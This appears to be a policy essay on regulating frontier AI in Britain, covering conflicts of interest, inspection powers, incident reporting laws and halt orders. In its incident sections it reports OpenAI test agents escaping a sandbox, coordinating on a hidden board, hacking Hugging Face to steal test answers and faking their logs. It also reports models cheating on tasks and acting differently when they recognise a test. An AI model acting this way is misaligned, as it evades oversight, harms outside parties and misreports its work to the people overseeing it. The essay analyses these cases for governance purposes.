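The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) spends British public money on high-risk science. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America and intended to keep his ARIA post, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026).

The UK Government's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019) allows board members to hold second jobs. They must tell the body's chair or the parent department in advance, declare their interests, and withdraw from decisions in which they have a financial interest. They must also avoid anything that people could reasonably see as a conflict, even if none exists.

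The science minister's letter to Chi Onwurah's committee, McDonald (2026), describes the process officials followed and gives the dates. Officials learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company was not to gain an advantage from ARIA's information. The job became public on 2 September. Two days later, in a letter from the House of Commons, Onwurah called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest", and on 6 September Clifford decided to resign. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced the decision, while Clifford said the reason was to avoid distracting from ARIA's work.

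Clifford was to remain as chair until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. For those two months, officials added further rules, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and fortnightly reports to the department. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported Onwurah's view that questions remained. Onwurah had asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by withdrawing from decisions. McDonald gave no example in reply, but said officials were looking at ways to strengthen the process.

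The rules applied to Clifford seem too weak for an AI regulator, although there is no evidence that he misused information or favoured Anthropic. ARIA funds many kinds of science, so its chair could withdraw from AI decisions and still have plenty to do, but almost every decision at an AI regulator would affect Anthropic or one of its competitors. A chair who withdrew from a meeting would also keep the knowledge they already had.

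An AI accountability body would therefore need a flat ban on its leaders working for AI developers or owning shares in them. It would also need a waiting period before leaders who leave can join a developer, which the code leaves to each body's rules. A long wait could put off good recruits, because they have few places other than AI developers to use their skills. The body could pay them during the wait and offer careers good enough that fewer want to leave.

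### Whether an independent body answers to anyone

The Supreme Court's majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* made a democratic argument as well as a historical one. It argued that voters have some control over officials because they can remove a president, who can in turn remove the officials, and that voters lose this control when officials are protected from removal by the president. The majority added that protected officials often become more obedient to Congress. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also warns that a regulator can become a threat, a risk that proposals for AI oversight rarely address.

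Accountability is a serious concern for a body that could stop a product millions of people use, but dismissal at will is a crude way to provide it. It lets a president fire a regulator for refusing to approve a friend's model as well as for incompetence, and voters are unlikely to have that decision in mind when they choose a president every four years.

Other institutions can hold the body to account without controlling each decision. In Britain, parliamentary committees can question its leaders and publish the answers. Onwurah's committee could not dismiss Clifford, but its letter helped bring about a change within days. MPs would find it harder to judge whether a regulator interpreted a cyber test correctly, so they would need their own technical advisers. The National Audit Office can examine whether a public body spends its money properly and gets good value, though usually long after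 the spending decisions are made.

Courts can overturn a decision if the body exceeded its powers, followed an unfair procedure or acted irrationally. In an ordinary judicial review, judges do not ask whether they would have made the same decision, so a developer that thinks the body has simply misread the evidence needs a separate right of appeal.

Elected politicians should also keep the decisions that are properly theirs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes that ministers set the limits on acceptable risk. If ministers had to publish those limits and any later instruction to change them, MPs could see whether a regulator had approved a model on the evidence or because a minister had changed the limits.

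## Powers to inspect models and check safety claims

An independent regulator can still misjudge a model if the developer controls what it sees. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was more hesitant in a private version. Its central estimate there was a speed-up of slightly under two times, and it accepted that the true figure could be higher. Anyone deciding whether to intervene would have wanted to read the private version, even though the public one wasn't false.

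### What a regulator needs to see

A body that judges frontier models may need the six kinds of access listed in the table. Each kind adds something to the one above it, and also exposes something new that attackers or rivals could steal.

| Access | What it adds | Security risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Query access (sending requests and reading the answers) | How the public version behaves, and whether users can get past its safeguards | Small, because customers have the same access, though the developer may see secret test questions |
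| Access without safeguards | What the underlying model can do | A thief with the tester's login gets an unprotected model |
| Model weights | How the model works inside, and how easily more training removes its safeguards | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Training and test records | How the developer made the model, and which results it kept to itself | Rivals could learn the developer's methods |
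| Internal deployments | Models the public never sees, and what they may do inside the company | Inspectors' connections give attackers another way into live systems |
| Interviews with staff | Doubts and disagreements that nobody wrote down | Inspectors leave with secrets in their heads |

Query access can prove that a product on sale gives dangerous answers, but not that a model is harmless, because a refusal may come from a filter that a more skilful user could get past. Testers learn more if they can also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Companies usually hide this from customers, partly because rivals could train their own models on it. But in early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR, the non-profit evaluator, raw chains of thought from their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February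 to March 2026)*.

A regulator would seldom need its own copy of a model's weights. Its staff could study the model on the developer's computers and check that customers are using the version they tested. Access to the weights matters most when a developer plans to publish them, because the regulator would then have to try retraining the model before release to find out how long its safeguards last.

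Records let a regulator check the reasoning behind a safety claim. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and thought it mostly presented the evidence clearly. In May METR (2026) was much more critical of a different Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, weaknesses that no experiment on the model would have exposed.

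Without inspection powers, a regulator would know least about internal deployment. Brinsa describes the date a model became available to most Anthropic staff as one of the most useful in METR's later work at the company, because some of those models never went on sale. With that date, a regulator could work out how long a model had been helping to build its successor before the public heard of the model.

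Interviews help explain the numbers. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the main reason for the company's faster progress. A regulator that read only the data would not have learned that the company's researchers disagreed about what it meant.

This access makes the inspector a target for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and ran up a large bill. In May METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The theft would have been far worse if the key had opened an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

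To protect developers' secrets, METR gives each unreleased model an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model writes (METR, 2026). New staff practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews, because even confirming that METR lacks access to something can give information away. A regulator would need at least this much care, because it would hold secrets from every large developer at once. Weights and training methods would be safer left with the developer, where inspectors could go to examine them.

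### Legal tools

Existing laws contain most of the tools a regulator would need. The simplest is an information notice, a legal demand for documents or answers by a deadline. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, such a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself only if the documents were not enough to judge whether the company had complied, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The office can demand access through an API or other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. This wording seems broad enough to cover a model without its safeguards, and perhaps the weights, though a developer might dispute that in court. Neither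 article mentions entering a company's offices or interviewing its staff.

Britain has fuller powers over online platforms. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require a platform to run a test while officials watch the results remotely. Ofcom can also interview staff, inspect premises and appoint an expert to report on a problem at the company's expense. Knowingly or recklessly giving Ofcom false information on an important point is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Parliament could copy these sections for AI developers with few changes, although the threat of prison would deter an executive in California less.

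Penalties for false statements help even a regulator with few staff, because a company's lawyers will check any answer that could lead to a prosecution. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also requires those largest developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But a regulator would struggle to prove that Anthropic's public claim was false when the company's central estimate was slightly below two, and it would also need the right to see the internal version.

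The British government has tried a less direct route with the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that it tabled in October 2026. Smith explains that if an energy company or data centre used a model, the developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. Ministers could then punish the developer for refusing an inspection or test. This would cover some very important uses, but the power would depend on who had bought the model, so a developer that kept a model to itself might escape the power.

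### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 Anthropic voluntarily gave METR much of the access that these laws would let a regulator demand, but kept most of the best evidence from the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

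Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as "employee-like access" and says evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Some critics worry even about free computing. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) argues for a network of independent institutes with their own computers and stable funding.

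METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main calculation used a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of doing the calculation gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR therefore also relied on other evidence, much of which readers can't see.

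Under the publication rules the two organisations had agreed, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

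METR saw enough information to disagree with part of Anthropic's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public saw much less, and Brinsa quotes METR as admitting that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

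Parliament could not see the missing material either. White (2026) refused to give it to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, and Liam Byrne replied the same day, asking for the full report by 11 December. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this did not justify withholding them from a committee that would read them in confidence. That argument seems right, provided the committee can protect the material as carefully as METR does.

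A law could give the regulator the whole report and let it decide what to publish after hearing the company's objections. Outside scientists would still be unable to check most of the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. A regulator's staff could share a mistaken assumption for years if no one else saw their data. So a company should have to justify each redaction, instead of removing anything it considers confidential.

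Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can also change the terms from one review to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had to be based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

### How far a test can support a legal decision

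A regulator that delays a launch may have to defend its tests in court. A test that reveals a dangerous ability is strong evidence. If a model breaks into a simulated network without help, for example, the developer can dispute only how realistic the network was.

A test that finds no problem is much weaker evidence than one that finds a problem. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 tasks. The chance that 100 test runs all go well is 0.999^100, or about 90%, so testers would probably miss the problem. They would need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000.

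Even 3,000 runs are enough only if the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Some models can recognise a test and may then act differently. More runs of the same test won't solve this, so the regulator also needs other evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour in real use.

The law can treat signs of danger and clean test results differently. A clear sign of danger could justify a temporary order, with a quick retest if the developer disputes the result. A clean result could remove one reason for delay, but it shouldn't certify the model as safe or protect the company if new evidence appears. When the evidence is unclear, the law has to assign the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, whereas the EU AI Office has to build its own case against a model that is already on sale.

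Exact numerical limits would be hard to enforce. If a legal duty began once a company's progress had doubled in speed, the company and the regulator could both cite METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 in their favor. Requiring the company to hand over its own estimate, along with its doubts about that estimate, would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to settle the true figure first.

A court would also want to know which version of the model the testers used, what instructions they gave it and how many runs failed. The regulator should keep these records and let the developer repeat the test. Otherwise a company could win its appeal because the regulator kept poor records, even if the danger was real.

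### Whether compulsion would cost Britain access

On 6 December 2026 the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He warned on the BBC that Britain might pass a law and lose "access to the frontier models" as a result. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, also relays a Guardian report that officials feared the UK AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. These losses are separate, because a company could keep selling to British customers while refusing to show the institute its next model, or show the institute the model but stop selling in Britain.

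Losing the models themselves would harm Britain, because it has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own and defenders need good models as much as attackers do. Smith cites a case from October in which someone used OpenAI's tools to discover a weakness in PHP, a programming language that experts think 70% of websites use. British organisations without such tools would be slower to find weaknesses in their own systems.

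Byrne replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had also called for testing before release to become the norm. That could happen without a law, so the two officials may disagree less than it first appears.

Britain has already lost access without imposing any mandate. In July, Byrne told ministers that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that Britain should gain leverage by buying enough chips, using more suppliers and building its own technology in selected fields, which may be good advice but will take years. The institute then lost early access in September. These events weaken the case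 for relying on goodwill, but they don't show that a mandate would be harmless.

The best available figures are only indirectly relevant. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no frontier testing law, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, though the EU gained its power to compel evaluations only in August 2026, so the full effect may not have appeared yet. The figures also concern releases to customers, and a company might be quicker to end testers' voluntary access than to give up a market.

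Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own. South Korea and China have both imposed compulsory rules on AI developers, but neither is a close precedent, because South Korea's fines are tiny and China has its own frontier developers. The claim is more convincing as a judgment about Britain's bargaining power, since a company that had to submit every model to British testers could launch elsewhere first.

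A narrower law would give companies less reason to stay out of Britain. Britain could start with a power to demand documents about models already on sale there, since their developers would lose customers by withdrawing. It could accept competent tests from the US or the EU, and order its own only when it had a specific concern. The government's amendment to the cyber bill would let ministers require tests, so in October it evidently thought some compulsion was worth the risk of deterring companies. These powers would still have done little about Mythos 5.1 while it was available only in the United States.

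## Mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses

A right to inspect is of limited use to a regulator that doesn't know where to look. A reporting duty makes developers tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. The EU, California and New York have written such duties into law, but OpenAI may not have been required to report the best-known AI incident of 2026 to any of them.

### What reporting laws require

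A reporting law has to specify who must report, which events count, how soon the report is due, who receives it, how much the public learns, and what happens to a company that doesn't report. The table compares five sets of rules for frontier developers as of early December 2026.

| Rule | In force? | What to report | Deadline | Who receives it | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
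| EU code of practice | Since August 2025, for companies that sign | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | As under the Act | None of its own, but the Act's fines still apply |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for the largest developers |
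| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | From 1 January 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Since January 2026 | No list of reportable events; developers must monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report on how they manage risk | None for a single incident | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |

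The EU code is voluntary, but signing it makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act. The Act does not set a reporting deadline in days. OpenAI has signed the code.

California's four kinds of critical safety incident are:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
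- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the first three all require actual harm. A government would usually hear about harm on that scale anyway. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law should at least cover stolen models and loss of control before anyone gets hurt.

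New York copied California's definition of an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and they give the Department of Financial Services broad power to write detailed rules, which might clear up some of the doubts about what counts. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a Californian company can't avoid it by having no office in the state. The Act now uses revenue rather than computing power to decide which developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Members of the public can report an incident, but only the authorities can enforce the Act, and the insurance publisher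 IRMI notes that individuals can't sue.

The American laws also require very little detail. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Under the EU code, a company reports the chain of events, the root cause and any related near misses, with updates every four weeks until it has resolved the problem. California's short form is a reasonable first alert, but it contains much too little to be the only compulsory document, because the state office would have to rely on the company's goodwill for everything else.

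The public sees even less, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, though there are so few frontier developers that many readers will be able to guess which ones are involved. The office may also pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. It must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

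### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had put the agents in a sandbox with no internet connection. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company.

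Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left each other messages on a hidden board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and some 700 joined the attack. The article draws on an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which also found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible (Reuters, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, 2026). The company published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, with a technical report and a link to METR's findings.

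OpenAI disclosed more than any law is known to have required, but it limited what the investigators could examine. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore knows much less about what the company knew at the time than about what the agents did.

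### Who had to report it, and by when

Most of the deadlines run from the moment a developer learns of its own involvement. If OpenAI learned of its involvement on 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's announcement, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 19 July, the EU code's five days on 21 July and California's 15 days on 31 July. OpenAI's public statement would have met the EU and California deadlines but missed New York's by two days. It is harder to say whether each law applied at all.

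California's emergency office decided that SB 53 did not require a report of the hack. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had been hurt, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had used every available means to finish their task. They found the test's design less of an obstacle, because OpenAI had meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the damage was small and far short of 50 deaths.

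The investigators' finding about faked logs makes deception easier to show, but they published it 16 days after Snow gave the state's view. This supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that a company often can't tell whether an event qualifies without the facts a report is supposed to produce. A developer should have to report on reasonable suspicion and be able to withdraw the report if the suspicion proves wrong.

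New York's amended Act had not taken effect. Even in 2027, the event would raise the same doubts because the definition is the same.

The case for a report was stronger in Europe. The code sets a specific five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI had signed it. But the Act's list of serious incidents doesn't mention cyber breaches. The Act also largely exempts models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, so OpenAI could have argued that one of its two models fell outside the law. The Commission couldn't fine anyone yet either. No report to the AI Office is publicly known, though a confidential one may exist.

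South Korea's law set no deadline for reporting an individual incident to the ministry. Britain had no reporting duty specific to AI developers, a gap that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since asked the government to close. If the agents reached personal data, European data protection law may have required Hugging Face to tell a regulator within 72 hours. But Hugging Face was the victim of the break-in, so it could not have told the regulator what the agents' instructions were or which safeguards were off.

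OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This suggests that the company doesn't expect a wider reporting duty to be much of a burden. Legislators should still decide for themselves which events must be reported, since OpenAI has an interest in how they are defined.

### Britain's cyber bill

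Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly covers organisations that others depend on, such as hospitals, energy companies, water suppliers and data centres. Under the existing rules, an operator has 72 hours to notify its regulator, which then tells the National Cyber Security Centre. The operator doesn't have to warn its customers. The government's factsheet, *Incident reporting*, gives both as reasons for change. The bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, both sent to the regulator and the centre at the same time. Technology providers would also have to tell customers about significant incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was still before Parliament at the end of the month.

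In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026), the UK government promised to look at how operators could identify and report near misses. Narayan told Parliament the same day that officials were also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A week later, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so the detailed duties don't exist yet. Smith complains that the government introduced the amendment at the last substantive stage, which left Parliament about a day to debate it.

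Even with the amendment, the law still concerns the security of essential services. It could cover an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network, but probably not a model that helps someone design a pathogen. It would apply to a developer only as a critical supplier to customers the law covers. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a British data centre, the data centre would have had 24 hours to report the attack, but OpenAI would not have had to report anything unless the later regulations applied to it.

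Politicians have also disagreed about near misses. In February an opposition spokesman, Ben Spencer, proposed that incident reports should say whether an autonomous or learning system had failed in a way not seen before in that sector, even if someone had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). This would have added one question to a form that operators had to fill in anyway, and could have helped regulators spot new kinds of failure early. In the Lords, Baroness Neville-Jones proposed limiting "incident" to events likely to cause harm, where the bill also included events merely capable of it, according to an amendment paper published by UK Parliament. For data centres she would have removed the words "could have had". The narrower wording would spare companies many pointless reports, but it could also leave out near misses, which are events that could have had an impact and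 didn't.

### Candour and punishment

OpenAI's openness did not protect it from legal action. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. His office had served the company with a subpoena by 2 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that Bonta sued in November, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack.

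The suit may be well founded, and OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long, since Hugging Face had gone public first. But if another company's agents have done something similar that no outsider has noticed, its lawyers now have a good reason to advise saying nothing.

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. This failure led to the confidential reporting scheme that NASA has run since 1976.

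A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a detachable strip that carries their name. NASA's analysts may phone to ask questions, and then they return the strip as proof of the report and keep no record of who wrote it. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence. To qualify for this protection, the person must have reported within ten days, broken the rule unintentionally, and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

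NASA's aviation reporting scheme has received more than two million reports in 50 years, or about 40,000 a year. That is far more than the number of crashes, so analysts can see the same mistake recurring before it kills anyone. The totals don't show how common each mistake is, because people choose whether to report, and those who expect to get caught have the most to gain from reporting. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. That record probably does more to encourage reporting than the wording of the immunity does.

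The irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May resembles the United crew's near miss. If someone at the company could have reported it safely, an outsider might have asked about it before the agents reached Hugging Face. The break-in damaged another company, so it is closer to a crash, and under aviation's rules OpenAI would get no immunity for it. That limit on immunity seems sensible. Alongside the voluntary scheme, aviation also requires operators to notify the NTSB of an accident immediately.

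Removing names from a report can't hide a frontier developer's identity, so a company needs a different kind of protection than a pilot does. The FAA also has a programme for this, under which it usually waives the fine if an airline reports its own violation before the agency discovers it, stops the violation and fixes the cause.

That programme has gone badly wrong at least once. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, and an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure while the airline kept flying them. Two FAA inspectors took the case to Congress. The agency then proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. An AI regulator that offered similar terms would first have to check that the developer had stopped the dangerous test.

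A federal regulator's promise not to impose a fine also binds only that regulator. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could still sue under state law, and so could the victims. Congress could block such suits, but it should be reluctant to do so when someone outside the company has suffered a loss. A rule that keeps near-miss reports out of court but lets anyone prove the underlying facts with other evidence would be easier to defend.

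### Too many reports, and too few

AI near misses could be very common. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app made a fake version and took a screenshot of that instead. If every such attempt counted as a near miss, a developer running thousands of agents might have to send the regulator hundreds of reports a day.

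Banking shows how many reports a mandatory rule can produce. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023, partly because banks can be penalized for failing to file a report but not for filing an unnecessary one. In 2018, the banks' trade association found that law enforcement followed up on only about 4% of its members' reports. That figure may understate the reports' value, since the association wants lighter rules and an unused report can become useful years later. But an office as small as the EU's could not handle even a small fraction of 4.6 million reports.

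A narrower definition of a reportable near miss would help. It might cover cases where an AI system reached a computer outside the test, defeated a control that the developer was relying on, or failed to cause harm only because of luck or somebody else's vigilance. This definition would include the malicious code that a maintainer rejected during the UK institute's July test, but not the fake web app.

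Deadlines can also differ. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice while a company is still dealing with an emergency, a full report afterwards, and periodic summaries for less urgent events. Companies would also have fewer forms to fill in if governments accepted each other's forms. SB 53 already lets California recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, although Congress hasn't passed one.

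*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the sorting of incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The state sends developers' reports to its cybersecurity centre (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Staff there will recognise password theft, but they may need help judging whether a model's odd behaviour in a test is a bug or a warning sign.

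So far there is more evidence of too few reports than of too many. Britain's existing cyber rules have often produced only a few dozen reports a year or fewer, according to Clifford Chance (2025), while the National Cyber Security Centre has often counted more than 100 nationally significant incidents. The two figures don't cover exactly the same organisations, but regulators also complained that they learned important details from the press. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told an August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. The company had not disclosed the incident, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover it.

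Some incidents go unreported because the developer hasn't noticed them. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company with poor monitoring may never face a deadline, while one that watches its agents closely will have to file more reports and will look worse. The law could correct this by requiring developers to monitor their agents and counting the days from when a competent developer would have noticed the incident. Arnold and Llerena warn of the same problem with risk assessments. If a report is due only when an assessment finds something, a company has a reason to assess less carefully, unless the law sets a minimum standard.

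### Protection for whistleblowers

When a company doesn't report an incident it knows about, the regulator is most likely to learn of it from an employee. Southwest's missed inspections became public because two people inside the FAA kept raising them.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the strongest protections cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a hidden message board may not qualify, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A frontier AI law should protect anyone who works for a developer, including contractors, because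 the first person to see an agent misbehave may well be outside the safety team.

The EU protects AI whistleblowers better than Britain does. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, whatever their role, and the AI Office has a confidential channel for them. Britain's general law protects workers who disclose crimes or dangers to health and safety, and the protection is strongest when they report to their employer or to a regulator on an official list. Britain has no frontier AI regulator, so an employee of an AI company has to guess which listed body, if any, is the right one.

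Contracts can silence people as effectively as the threat of dismissal. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. A reporting law should void any such promise when someone takes a safety concern to the regulator, and this protection should be worded so that an employee can understand it without paying a lawyer.

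## The power to halt: what can be stopped, when and for how long

A regulator that learns of a serious incident may need to stop the system involved before anyone has finished investigating. A halt order can do that, but it can mean anything from a month's delay to a permanent ban, and evidence that justifies a delay may not justify a ban. The EU already has such a power. The UK government has rejected one for Britain, but is asking Parliament for a different power that could have much the same effect on a hospital or an energy company.

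### From a delay to a withdrawal

The mildest order delays a release while the developer finishes its tests or repairs a flaw. A regulator can also limit a model that is already on sale, for example by switching off its access to the web or restricting it to customers the developer has vetted. Suspension takes the whole model offline temporarily. Withdrawal takes it off the market until the developer shows that it has fixed the problem, so it may be permanent. A regulator could also make a developer pause a training run or stop using a model inside the company. Such an order would not affect customers at first, but it would interrupt the developer's most valuable work.

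No country is known to have a full set of these orders for frontier models. The table gives one workable scheme. Its suggested time limits are short because frontier models go out of date quickly.

| Order | Trigger | Who must prove what | Who signs | Longest duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Safety evidence is missing, or a test has found a serious flaw | The developer shows that it probably meets the published safety limits | A senior official | 30 days, renewable once | Tribunal, with a decision in 14 days |
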